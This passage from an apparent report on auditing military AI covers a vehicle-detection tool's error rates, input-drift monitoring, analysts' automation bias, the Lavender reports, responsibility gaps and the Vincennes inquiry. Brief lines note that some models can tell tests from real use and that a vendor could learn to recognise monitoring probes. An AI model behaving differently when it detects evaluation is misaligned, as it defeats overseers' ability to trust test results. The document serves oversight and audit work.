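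The error rate can also rise when the tool is working exactly as before. On the plain, 190 of the 200 daily flags were right and 10 were wrong. Suppose most of the enemy's vehicles leave and the right flags fall to 73 a day, while the tool still flags 10 tractors. The error rate rises from 5% to 12% (10 in 83). An auditor who looked only at the percentage would ask the contractor to repair a model that has nothing wrong with it. The auditor could avoid that mistake by checking the number of wrong flags per hour of footage, which has not changed.

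To find out whether an update caused the problem, the auditor can run the old and new versions on the same pictures. If the new version does worse on the original test pictures, the update is the cause. If both do well on those pictures but badly in the valley, the cause is the terrain, the camera or the enemy. Comparing flags from old and new cameras over the same orchards can help show whether it is the camera. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by the German sensor maker Hensoldt and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, lists monitoring in the field with baseline models as a way to keep defence systems reliable.

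Some hospitals make this comparison before an update can do harm. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a "silent mode", in which a model processes real patients' images before clinicians see any of its results. A ministry could run each new version of the vehicle tool in silent mode over the valley for a week and compare its results with those of the approved version.

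### How far test results carry over

Detectors of this kind often do much worse in conditions they weren't trained on. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance*, a 2025 survey, cites detectors that lost 30% and 50% of their performance when researchers moved them from ground-level photographs to drone images. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* that even detectors trained on aerial images do worse in a new region, because roads, vehicle types, light and camera angles differ.

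Liezenga and colleagues tested eight families of freely available detectors, trained on civilian pictures, on a task close to the vehicle tool's. The test used 3,316 frames from 80 videos of people and vehicles, including tanks, at military sites in France and Norway. The frames had never been public, so no detector could have trained on them. Detectors were scored on average precision, which runs from 0 to 100% and falls when a detector misses objects or reports ones that aren't there. The best detector reached 29.3%. On small objects seen from the air, no detector got above 10% on a stricter version of the score.

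After further training on drone pictures of Chinese cities, the detectors' best score from the air rose from 18.7% to 27.1%, but their best score from the ground fell from 29.7% to 21.9%. An update can thus improve performance in one condition and worsen it in another, which is a good reason to repeat the estimates for each condition after every update.

These figures don't predict how a purpose-built military tool would score, because none of the detectors had trained on military pictures of this kind. All the aerial frames came from France and all the ground-level ones from Norway, so the effects of viewpoint and place are hard to separate. The experiment does support the paper's conclusion that training on pictures from the intended setting is still crucial.

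Testing in the wrong place can mislead even when the training was broad. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a weapon trained on many landscapes but validated only in temperate Europe. As engineers adjust it to do well in those trials, it may get worse in the tropics without anyone noticing, because nobody tests it there. Simulation can fill some of the gaps. *Multiple Distribution Shift -- Aerial (MDS-A)* (2025) provides simulated aerial images in six kinds of weather, so testers can try a detector in conditions it has not trained on. A simulated snowstorm is weaker evidence than a real one, but testers can use it at any time of year.

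### Warning signs before outcomes arrive

The system's input images are available immediately, but a patrol may not discover that a flagged vehicle is a tractor until nine days later. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) separates detecting a shift in the inputs from measuring performance, because only measuring performance requires ground truth, which is often late, costly or missing in medicine too.

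One common method, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, measures the largest gap between two distributions. Suppose that 95% of the 1,000 pictures in the approval tests had less than 10% tree cover, but only half of the first 200 flagged pictures from the valley do. The gap is 45 percentage points. If nothing had changed, chance would produce a gap of more than about 11 points only one time in twenty. The ministry would know on the first day that the tool was working on pictures unlike those in the approval tests.

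Such an alarm does not show that errors have increased, because the tool might handle trees well. With 10,000 pictures on each side, even a gap of two points sets it off, and a shift that small may not matter. Input monitoring can also miss a rise in errors. A good decoy looks like a tank, so the pictures seem normal while the error rate climbs. The tool's average confidence is also easy to monitor, and the staff in the environmental-permit project that Waltersdorfer and colleagues describe wanted to follow it over time for each kind of detail. But it can miss the same errors, since the tool may be confident about a decoy.

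*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the radiology department at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, uses these signals to monitor 17 imaging algorithms that together run more than 10,000 times a week. Staff compare scanner settings and patients' characteristics with the development data. An alert goes out when a new scanner model appears or a value falls outside the range seen before. Control charts, which mark the limits of normal variation, track how often each algorithm runs.

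Two of the most useful warnings came from those simple counts. The weekly runs of two algorithms dropped to zero because images no longer reached them. In one case someone had changed the description of a type of scan, and in the other the technical architecture had changed. No accuracy test would have caught this, because there were no results to test. Cook and colleagues are reporting on their own products and don't estimate how many problems their monitoring missed, so their account supports using simple signals but doesn't show that they are enough.

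For the vehicle tool, a control chart centered on 200 flags a day would have limits at about 158 and 242 if the flags arrived independently. It would reveal a broken data link within a day but not the problem in the valley, because the daily count did not change there.

### Systems built on language models

The agent that summarises the day's flags for the commander might use a language model that runs on the vendor's servers. The auditor would then have no file to fingerprint, and the vendor could replace the model overnight without changing its name.

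Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, measured how often something like this may happen. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 commercial access points for language models, from 10 providers. Each time they asked for one token (a word or part of a word) and recorded the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate even when nobody has changed anything, so the researchers compared averages over successive days and counted only very large jumps.

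The method detected 37 suspected changes. Of the providers asked about them, two did not reply and two declined to give details, so none of the changes has an official explanation. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and on one large gateway only 23% of the access points that responded supplied the probabilities it needs. A vendor could also learn to recognise the probe. An hourly test costs only about 14 cents a year, so a ministry might as well run it and investigate when it signals a change.

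Other tests need only the model's answers. *KBF* (2026) compares a suspect service with an official reference version, using questions at the edge of what the model knows. It detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a dishonest seller money, and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. No false alarms in 16 trials is compatible with a rate as high as 17%, by the same calculation used for the ambulances. A ministry that hosts the model on its own servers can compare fingerprints instead.

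A fielded system is also hard to check because its outputs can vary when a task is repeated. Besides the randomness in how a model chooses words, Chauvin and colleagues explain, its probabilities shift with the other requests its server is handling at the same moment. The auditor should therefore run each task several times. If the auditor ran every task only once, an agent that always fails on the same tenth of its tasks and an agent that fails on any task one time in ten would both score about 90%. The ministry could keep the first agent away from the tasks it can't do, but it would need to check every answer from the second.

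Open-ended tasks, such as writing a summary, have no single right answer. The auditor can break a summary into checkable claims, such as the place, the number of vehicles and the time, and count the claims that the items flagged that day don't support. Omissions need a separate count, because a summary that leaves out a military column at a bridge may contain no false statement. Two graders will sometimes disagree about what was important enough to include, and the report should state how often they did.

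The way people phrase requests is part of the conditions of use, and testers may not reproduce it. Kwik imagines a targeting adviser that worked well in trials but put speed before accuracy when officers under pressure wrote more urgent prompts. Some models can also tell tests from real use, which makes test results weaker evidence of how they behave in use.

### Which technical claims an audit can verify

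The answers below assume that the auditor has the files, the logs and ground truth for the sampled cases.

| Claim about the system | Can an audit verify it? | Evidence, and its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Every workstation has the approved model and settings | Yes | Fingerprints and settings, for the day of the check |
| At most 8% of last month's flags were wrong | Yes, with a stated confidence | Random sample of several hundred flags |
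| The tool finds nearly all military vehicles | In part | Second search of footage without flags; the searchers may miss the same vehicles |
| The tool works equally well in all approved conditions | In part | Separate samples; some conditions produce too few flags |
| Present inputs resemble those in the approval tests | In part | Comparison of recorded properties, such as tree cover; others may have changed |
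| The latest update did not make the tool worse | In part | Both versions on the same pictures; other pictures may give another result |
| The vendor has not changed a language model on its own servers | In part | Repeated probes; small changes may escape, and the cause stays unknown |
| The agent's summaries are accurate | In part | Repeated runs and claim-by-claim grading; graders may disagree |
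| The tool never flags an ambulance | No | Tests can only put an upper limit on the rate |
| The model contains no hidden fault | No | A search can find faults but cannot prove that there are none |
| The tool will perform as well in the next valley | No | Past results support a forecast only if conditions stay similar |

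## Checking how people use the system and who answers for it

Technical checks on the vehicle tool end at the flag on the analyst's screen. Whether a wrong flag causes harm depends on people. The analyst may catch the mistake or let it through, and the unit may not have had permission to use the tool there. The mistakes may mostly affect one district. If one of them leads to a farmer's death, someone has to answer for it. An auditor can gather evidence on all of this, but some of the family's questions will be legal or moral, and the auditor can't answer those from logs.

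### Why a low rejection rate proves little

Analysts are supposed to catch the tool's mistakes, and automation bias is a major reason they may fail. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) contrasts this bias with algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject advice that should be followed. An analyst with algorithm aversion will reject correct identifications of tanks, so some reliance on the tool is sensible.

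An auditor who wants to know whether analysts rely on the tool too much may start with the number of flags they reject, because the log already contains it. Suppose they reject 4 of the day's 200, or 2%. Each row of this table would produce that figure, if analysts never reject a correct flag:

| Tool's error rate | Wrong flags per day | Caught | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 5% | 10 | 4 | 6 |
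| 12% | 24 | 4 | 20 |

The same 2% rejection rate could come from an excellent tool with careful analysts, or from a failing tool whose analysts miss five of every six errors. A higher rejection rate is no more reassuring by itself. If an analyst rejected ten flags a day at random, the rejection rate would match the approved 5% error rate, but the analyst would catch only one wrong flag every two days on average.

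To find out which row is true, the auditor needs ground truth for a sample of flags, including accepted ones. Collecting it is slow in war, so the auditor can instead run a test with known answers.

### A test with planted errors

The ministry can test reviewers by giving them a mix of correct flags and known errors. The errors can be the tool's own past flags that patrols found to be tractors and sheds. If the reviewers see 50 of these errors and reject 35, their catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 81%.

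With ten wrong flags a day, a 70% catch rate lets three through, and the interval allows for about two to four. If the ministry required reviewers to catch 90%, they have clearly failed. If it required 80%, the result is disappointing but doesn't quite rule that rate out, and the ministry should plant more errors before drawing a conclusion. If the tool goes wrong and 840 extra errors build up under a quarterly audit, analysts would let through 252 of them at a 70% catch rate, three times as many as at 90%.

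If the organisers of the exercise put 50 errors among 100 flags, the reviewers will soon notice that half are wrong and look harder than they would on shift. To keep the errors at 5%, the exercise needs 1,000 flags, which is five days' work. The organisers also have to score the reviewers' decisions on the 950 correct flags, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 50 errors.

The total can hide large differences between reviewers. Suppose five of them saw ten errors each and caught 10, 9, 8, 5 and 3. The total, 35 out of 50, doesn't show that only the last two need help. These differences also make the true interval wider than 56% to 81%, because the calculation treats the 50 answers as independent when they partly depend on which reviewers took the course.

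Reviewers in an exercise know that someone is watching. The auditor can check how much this matters by comparing viewing times. If reviewers spent 15 seconds on each picture in the exercise but only about four in the field log, the 70% figure probably overstates how well they do in the field. Planting errors in live work would give a better answer, but a ministry shouldn't try it unless it can guarantee that the software will withdraw every planted flag before it reaches the intelligence desk.

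### What experiments have found

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online in a simulated drone operation. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

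When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases in the laboratory and 67.3% online. Their accuracy in those rounds fell from an initial 72.1% to 53.8% in the laboratory, and from 65.0% to 41.3% online. The robot had told them beforehand that it could be wrong. A humanlike manner made little difference, since the version closest to the vehicle tool, which gave its verdicts only in a text box, still changed people's minds in 65.1% of cases.

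These figures don't predict how often a trained analyst would defer to a machine. The participants weren't soldiers, and they relied on their memory of a briefly shown image, whereas an analyst can look at the image again. Holbrook and colleagues say the task does not resemble real military procedure. But the experiment does show how readily people defer to a machine of unknown accuracy when they are unsure of what they saw. Participants who deferred had started out less confident (about 49 out of 100) than those who didn't (about 66).

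Horowitz and Kahn ran a larger experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy's, and then received advice from what they were told was an algorithm or a human analyst. The advice was right or wrong at random. Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. This figure is not directly comparable with the much higher ones from Holbrook and colleagues, because it includes rounds in which the advice matched the first answer and left nothing to change. It also includes changes from wrong to right, so it measures the influence of advice rather than automation bias alone.

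People who knew least about AI deferred to the algorithm and changed their answers about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% among those with a moderate background and fell to 16% among those with the most. These backgrounds weren't randomly assigned, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the pattern. Still, a ministry that gives its analysts a half-day introduction to AI shouldn't assume that the course has made them more careful. Testing them with planted errors before and after the course would show whether it had.

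Smaller results support this. In *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, participants had to pick out a terrorist from a set of people. Practically nobody chose person C unaided, but 35% did after hearing that an AI had chosen C. In the experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. The same effect could bias the ground truth in an audit. An analyst who has spent a year with the vehicle tool may have learned to see churned earth as a sign of tanks, so those who judge the sample should be people who have never used the tool.

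Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the machine's advice, which other researchers had tried with planning healthy meals. A ministry could turn this into a permanent measurement. On a small random share of pictures, some flagged and some not, the workstation would first show the picture without a box and ask what the analyst sees. The log would then contain judgements from before and after the tool's advice. Once the ground truth is known, the auditor could tell how often the tool had changed an analyst's mind for the worse.

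### The reports on Lavender

An audit of approvals would have mattered a great deal for Lavender, the Israeli system that, according to journalists, ranks people by how likely they are to be militants. On 3 April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported on it in the sister publications +972 and Local Call, drawing on six unnamed intelligence officers. According to the extract in Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check why the machine had chosen someone. One source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the person was male. They did this even though they knew that the system made what were regarded as errors in about 10% of cases.

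The Guardian published similar testimony. Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* cites one source who claimed to have had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval", and another who described constant pressure to produce more targets.

The Israeli army (IDF) denies the central claims. It told the Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and that it uses no AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict who is one. According to a longer statement by the IDF (2024), last updated on 19 October 2026, an analyst must examine the intelligence independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and a commander decides whether to strike. Under these procedures, being in the database can't be the sole basis for treating someone as a target.

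Neither side has shown enough to settle the matter. Fortune (2024) notes that +972 shared the officers' accounts with the Guardian, so the two reports don't confirm each other independently. Six people's accounts also can't establish how common a practice was across an army. The army describes its rules but cites no records of how officers followed them. Its description and the officers' accounts could both be true, because officers can break a rule or follow it only superficially. But the two sides directly contradict each other on whether the software marks people as likely militants. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

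The army's own procedures would make good audit criteria. An auditor with access to the logs could take a random sample of approved targets and check which intelligence the analyst opened after Lavender produced a name, and how long the analyst and the approving officer spent on the file. The auditor could also use the logs to find out how often they rejected a name. This would show whether the 20 seconds were a final check after hours of work by others or the only human review. The auditor would also have to find out what counted as an error in the 10% figure and who checked for errors. If the system marked 37,000 people at its peak, as one of the Guardian's sources said, 10% would be 3,700 people. Checking that the person is male would catch hardly any of them, because it would miss every man marked by mistake.

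Such an audit could establish whether officers followed the rules, but not whether the rules were good enough or how many civilian deaths would be excessive for a given target, which is a legal and moral judgement. Reviewing the system before fielding it might not have helped either. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) think that Lavender could in principle pass an Article 36 review, and that the problem lies more in how the military uses it.

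### What an approval has to show

On 16 September 2026, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a hearing of the US Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." Military Times reports that she doubted whether someone who supervises several AI systems can recognise a wrong recommendation and step in before it does harm. She said the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system.

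Her remark suggests that, besides the click, an auditor of the vehicle tool should check what information was on the screen, how long the flag stayed there, and whether the analyst could refuse it. The log shows the first two. The third is harder to establish, because an analyst may have a "reject" button and still know that using it often will bring trouble. The auditor can compare acceptance rates before and after a commander demanded more targets, look up what happened to analysts who rejected unusually many, and interview some of them without their supervisors. If the acceptance rate jumps in the week of the demand and the pictures haven't changed, the analysts were probably responding to the commander.

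Küsters and Conradie's main argument in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (2026) is that the United States and Israel both give people formal authority to veto each recommendation, but speed, incentives and automation bias make that authority meaningless. They rely largely on press investigations and other people's legal analysis, so their account of what happens in practice is no better supported than the reports on Lavender. Their diagnosis is still plausible, and an auditor with access to the logs could test it.

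Other witnesses at the hearing asked whether the evidence exists. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, asked how far the Pentagon verifies the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, warned that some AI systems may be hard to audit afterwards. Since then, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) has listed questions for defence officials about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians. If nobody checks what the strikes hit, officials can't say how many errors the approval procedure stops.

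With good records, an auditor can report, for example, that analysts caught 70% of planted errors and looked at the typical flag for four seconds. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but measurement alone can't establish whether four seconds is appropriate. That depends on what happens after an analyst accepts a flag. Four seconds may be fine if the only result is that a second drone takes another look, but may be reckless if the result is artillery fire.

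### Use beyond the approved purpose

The ministry approved the tool for particular places and users, and for a particular purpose. Use outside the approved places is the easiest breach to find, because the log records where each picture was taken. If 480 of the month's 6,000 flags are over villages, the unit has used the tool outside those places.

To check whether users were trained, the auditor compares the analysts' codes with the list of people who passed the training. A code may not identify who was working, because people share logins. If flags are accepted under code A-17 for 19 hours without a break, several people are probably using it, and some of them may never have taken the training.

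Purpose is harder to check because the log doesn't record it, so the auditor has to infer it from where the flags go. Suppose the ministry approved the vehicle tool to help the intelligence desk decide where to look again. If accepted flags reach an artillery unit within two minutes and nobody requests a second picture, the tool is in effect choosing targets. The tool's log stops at the intelligence desk, so the auditor also needs records from the desk and the artillery unit.

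The way a system is used can change without anyone deciding that it should. Assaad and Dorsey describe how Project Maven, an American system, began as a tool for analysing video and came to be used for targeting as operators experimented with it. They call this "intention creep" and argue that such a change calls for a fresh legal review. Because each step looks small next to the one before, an auditor should compare present use with the original approval, even if the unit has worked this way since last year.

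Some misuse leaves no trace in any log. For example, an analyst can photograph the screen or copy a list of coordinates into another program. Auditors may discover this through interviews, or from a strike on a place that the tool flagged but that never appeared in the desk's messages.

Suppose the auditor finds that the unit ran the tool over villages 480 times and that nobody had extended the approval. The commander may still have acted properly if he had a warning of tanks among the houses and no other way to look for them. The ministry can prepare for such cases with a rule that lets a commander go beyond the approval for 24 hours if he records the reason. The auditor can then count the exceptions and tell a single emergency from a new way of using the tool, such as thirty exceptions in a month, which somebody should have approved or stopped. Someone must still judge whether an emergency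 justified the risk to the villagers, and the recorded reason helps with that judgement about necessity but doesn't settle it.

### Unequal error

People who live under the drones may ask whether the tool makes more mistakes about them than about their neighbours. This question can mean several things, and the answers may conflict. Suppose we have the flags from two districts over about six days, we know whether each one was correct, and every wrong flag marks a civilian vehicle.

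| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 1,000 | 250 |
| Wrong flags | 50 | 50 |
| Civilian vehicles in the footage | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 5% | 20% |
| Share of civilian vehicles flagged | 5% | 1% |

A flag in the south is four times as likely to be wrong as one in the north, but a northern farmer's tractor is five times as likely to be flagged as a southern farmer's. The first comparison matters to an analyst deciding how far to trust a flag, and the second matters to the farmer. Retraining can't simply remove this conflict. As long as military vehicles make up a different share of the traffic in each district, an imperfect tool can equalise both error rates only by detecting a larger share of the military vehicles in one district than in the other. The ministry has to choose which inequality to accept and whose interests to put first.

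Auditors can estimate the share of flags that are wrong from a sample of flags. To estimate the risk to civilian vehicles, they must also search unflagged footage and count the vehicles that the tool did not flag. Another comparison is how often analysts catch wrong flags in each region. If they catch 80% in the north and 50% in the south, civilians in the south are worse protected for reasons unrelated to the software.

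The auditor can't directly compare drivers by language or religion because the log records neither, and the district is at best a rough substitute. Patrols also go where it is safe. If they rarely visit the south, wrong flags there will go uncounted, and the system will look more accurate there than it is. The auditor should report each district's error rates together with the number of flags that had ground truth, so that readers can see which rates rest on very little data.

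When a targeting system assesses people, the auditor has to examine its definition of a target before counting errors against it. At the September hearing, Mysyshyn said that AI will not correct a targeting process that people build on the assumption that certain demographic traits make someone a lawful target. An audit that compares error rates won't correct it either. If the process counts every man of a certain age in a certain district as a militant, marking such a man isn't an error by that standard, and the error rate may be low and equal for every group. An auditor who finds such a definition should ask lawyers whether it is lawful.

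### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem the "responsibility gap" in 2004. People are normally held responsible for what a machine does because they can know how it will behave and can control it. But a machine that learns from data during or after its construction follows rules that nobody wrote, and its makers may be unable to predict what it will do. Matthias argued that if they can't predict or control it, it is unfair to hold them responsible, and nobody else is better placed to take responsibility. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept the gap.

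Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. Suppose such a weapon kills people who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned that it could make mistakes, and they could not foresee its choices. The commander ordered it into action but did not choose its targets. Punishing the machine makes no sense because it can't suffer. Sparrow held that fighting a war justly requires that someone can be held responsible for such deaths, and concluded that using these weapons would be unethical.

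One reply is that good records close the gap, because they show who knew what and who did what. Three versions of the farmer's death test this reply.

In the first, the contractor knew that the tool was wrong 12% of the time among orchards and left this out of its report. In the second, the commander knew that the approval excluded orchards and used the tool there anyway to save time. Records make it fairly clear who was responsible in each, when otherwise the contractor and the commander could have blamed each other or the software. Many apparent gaps in responsibility probably come from missing evidence.

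In the third case, the unit uses the approved version in an approved area. The tractor is towing a long pipe under a tarpaulin, and from the air it looks like a tank. The analyst opens the full-resolution picture, studies it for twenty seconds and accepts the flag. An officer requests a second picture, and it looks the same. The records are perfect and prove that everyone did what they should have done, but they don't establish who deserves blame and make it harder to pretend that somebody does.

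The ministry approved a 5% error rate, so it expected ten wrong flags a day and could have worked out that some would get past the analysts. The official who accepted that rate can and should be made to explain and defend the decision. If the defence is sound, because the alternative was to fight with no warning of tanks at all, then the official took a reasonable risk, and nobody is to blame for the farmer's death even though someone has answered for the decision.

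Another answer is to assign responsibility in advance. Assaad and Dorsey write that commanders remain responsible for verifying targets whatever technology they use, and that the law does not let them pass this duty to a machine. This makes clear who was responsible for verification, which is also the aim of the tracing condition for meaningful human control. It doesn't show that a commander who verified a target properly deserves punishment if the verification fails. Criminal law is mostly consistent with this distinction. International courts convict commanders of their subordinates' crimes only if the commanders knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to act. Records are strong evidence of what a commander knew, but judges have to decide what a careful officer would have asked and therefore what the commander should have known.

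Sparrow's argument is weaker for the vehicle tool than for an autonomous weapon, because an analyst stands between the flag and the strike. But that analyst may be too easy to blame. The log records A-17's click to a tenth of a second, while the decision that left one person with 200 flags a day may be unrecorded, or appear only in the minutes of a meeting that nobody thinks to request. An auditor who works only from the log will find the most evidence against the analyst, who has the least power. The ministry should keep equally good records of who set the staffing, who accepted the 5% and who read the test results.

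Auditing can also narrow the gap over time. If reports from different units were pooled, as Kwik proposes, someone could notice that the mistake over a pipe under a tarpaulin had happened again. Once the ministry has warned its commanders, the mistake is foreseeable, and a commander who ignores the warning can fairly be blamed for the next one. The warning comes too late for the first farmer, whose family may never have anyone to blame, but the state can still admit the error and pay compensation without identifying a culprit.

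## Reconstructing what happened after an incident

Suppose artillery fires on the tractor that the vehicle tool flagged in log entry 48,213, and kills the farmer. Routine checks can show the ministry how often the tool is wrong and how often analysts catch its mistakes, but not why this flag led to a death. To find out why, an investigator has to work back through the records from the death, put the events in order, and test which of them affected the outcome.

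### From the records to the causes

Evidence starts to disappear within hours, often because of well-meant repairs. A technician may reinstall the software to get the tool working by evening, for example, and wipe the old settings. Before anyone repairs anything, the investigator should copy the log, the original picture, the model with its settings, and the messages of the intelligence desk and the artillery. Someone outside the unit should hold a second set of copies with their digital fingerprints. The analyst, the desk officer and the gunners should each give their account separately, before discussing the incident or seeing the log, because people's memories tend to become alike when they compare them.

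The investigator then builds a single timeline from sources whose clocks may disagree. In this invented case, both logs record the message that carried the flag from the tool to the desk. The tool's log shows it leaving at 09:14:14, and the desk's log shows it arriving at 09:12:44. The message arrived almost at once, so the desk's clock was 90 seconds slow. Without this correction, the desk would appear to have sent the coordinates to the artillery at 09:13:30, 39 seconds before the flag appeared in the tool's log at 09:14:09. The investigator might then conclude that the target came from somewhere else and that the tool had nothing to do with the death.

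| Corrected time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:09 | Flag appears | Tool's log |
| 09:14:13 | A-17 accepts it | Tool's log |
| 09:14:14 | Desk receives it | Both logs |
| 09:15:00 | Desk sends coordinates to the artillery | Desk's log, corrected |
| About 09:20 | Artillery fires | Two gunners' memories |

The last column matters because readers of a finished timeline easily forget that some of its entries are measurements and others are recollections.

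Next comes the replay. The investigator runs the original picture through version 2.3 again with the threshold at 0.60. If the tool draws the same box with the same confidence, 0.71, the preserved picture and software are enough to reproduce the flag, and the investigator can start changing one thing at a time:

| Change | Confidence | Flag? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | Yes |
| Previous software version | 0.70 | Yes |
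| Tractor removed, churned earth left | 0.66 | Yes |
| Churned earth replaced with grass, tractor left | 0.41 | No |

The latest update made no difference, and the tool was reacting mostly to the earth. But if the tractor and the earth had each been enough to raise a flag, removing either one alone would have left the score above 0.60, and neither would have seemed to matter. The investigator therefore also has to try removing both.

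A-17 has already seen the picture, so the investigator can test other analysts instead. Suppose the investigator mixes it in with ordinary flags and shows it to 20 analysts from other units under the conditions A-17 had, with six flags waiting and no confidence figure. Fourteen accept it. Another 20 analysts have no queue and must open the full-resolution picture, and four of them accept it. Most analysts would probably have made A-17's mistake that morning, so replacing A-17 would do little good. If only one of the first 20 had accepted the flag, the investigator would have reason to look more closely at how A-17 works.

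The farmer's death had a system cause (the tool had learned to react to churned earth), a human cause (A-17 accepted the flag in 4.4 seconds without opening the picture) and an organisational cause (the unit was using the tool among trees, with too few analysts). The farmer might have lived if any one of these had been absent, so there is little point in asking which was the real cause. Separating them helps show who can fix what, though it doesn't settle who deserves blame. The contractor can retrain the model but can't give the unit more analysts, and if the report stops at A-17's decision, neither the model nor the staffing will change.

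### When replay fails

Replay often fails because an input is missing. If the unit kept only a compressed copy of the picture, the tool may score it 0.57 and raise no flag. The investigator then knows that the copy differs from the original in a way that affects the score, but still doesn't know what the tool reacted to in the field. Replaying a tool that follows vehicles from frame to frame also requires the earlier frames.

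The software may have changed as well, or a vendor may have withdrawn it. Even with the right file, the small differences between graphics chips matter if the original score was 0.601, though they are harmless at 0.71.

Language models' outputs vary from run to run, so an investigator who has every input and the right version of the model may still be unable to reconstruct what happened. Suppose the agent that reported a non-existent column at the bridge does so again in 3 of 200 reruns. The investigator then knows that the agent can make this mistake, at a rate of about 1.5%, but not what caused it in the original run. If none of the 200 reruns repeats the mistake, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, so the reruns don't clear the agent. Testing one factor at a time also takes many runs. To find out reliably whether a particular instruction doubles the rate from 1.5% to 3%,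 the investigator needs about 1,500 runs with the instruction and 1,500 without it. If several agents were exchanging messages, one different word early in a rerun can change what all of them do afterwards.

In such cases the investigator has to rely on comparing the records made at the time, as the inquiries into two incidents 38 years apart did.

### The *Vincennes* and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, during a gun battle with small Iranian boats, the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with some 290 people on board. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the airliner for an F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry and reported it in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988).

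The ship's combat system, Aegis, had recorded on magnetic tape what its radar measured and which buttons many of the operators pressed. A courier took the tapes off the ship two days later, and a naval laboratory in Virginia signed for them, copied them and extracted the data. Fogarty's team fitted the crew's testimony into a timeline built from the tapes, and underlined the events that came from the tapes. The recordings contradicted much of what the ship had reported later that day:

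| | Ship's report | Tapes, at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 7,800 feet, descending | 12,950 feet, climbing |
| Speed | 445 knots | 385 knots |
| Transponder | Military code linked to Iranian F-14s | Civilian code only |

The tapes showed where one of the wrong numbers probably came from. A supervisor remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet, an altitude it passed through 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it fell towards the sea.

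They also helped explain the military code. The operator who announced it had selected the airliner on his console as it took off, and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. The airliner flew on, but the device that read transponder signals kept receiving them from the area around the airport, which the Iranian air force also used. A military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the code. Fogarty could establish how the operator had set his console, but not which aircraft, if any, had sent the code.

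The frigate *Sides*, 18 miles away, provided a useful check on the tapes, because a radar fault would have corrupted them as well as the screens. *Sides* had no tapes of its own, but members of its crew remembered a climbing aircraft transmitting a civilian code, and its captain had judged the aircraft no threat.

By then, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had already told the public that the plane was diving outside its normal air corridor at more than 500 miles an hour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Fogarty found that it was climbing inside the corridor at a lower speed.

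Aegis was highly automated, but it did not learn. It followed rules that engineers had written, so investigators could compare its behavior with its designers' intentions, and they concluded that it had worked as designed. That comparison is often impossible for a model trained on pictures, because nobody specified what score a tractor on churned earth should get. Aegis's design could still do harm even when the system worked as intended. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude, and the transponder reader did not follow the selected aircraft automatically. Fogarty recommended reviewing both.

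The human and organisational causes were closely connected. A petty officer called out falling altitudes, and the captain's air-defence adviser passed them on without checking the readout in front of him. The captain had reorganised his team for the Gulf. Under the new arrangement, this adviser sat beside him and also handled radio reports, while a less experienced officer coordinated the ship's own air defence. General George Crist, who headed the regional command, thought the change had removed a double check.

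Nobody could explain from the tapes why the petty officer reported a descent when his own display would have shown a climb, which Crowe called the most puzzling mistake of all. Two medical specialists suggested that, under stress and convinced he was watching an F-14, he had unconsciously fitted the data to what he expected. Fogarty thought it also possible that he had confused range with altitude, or had called out only ranges, which others mistook for altitudes. The laboratory could not extract the display data for the captain and his two main advisers, so investigators could not tell from the tapes what any of them had on screen.

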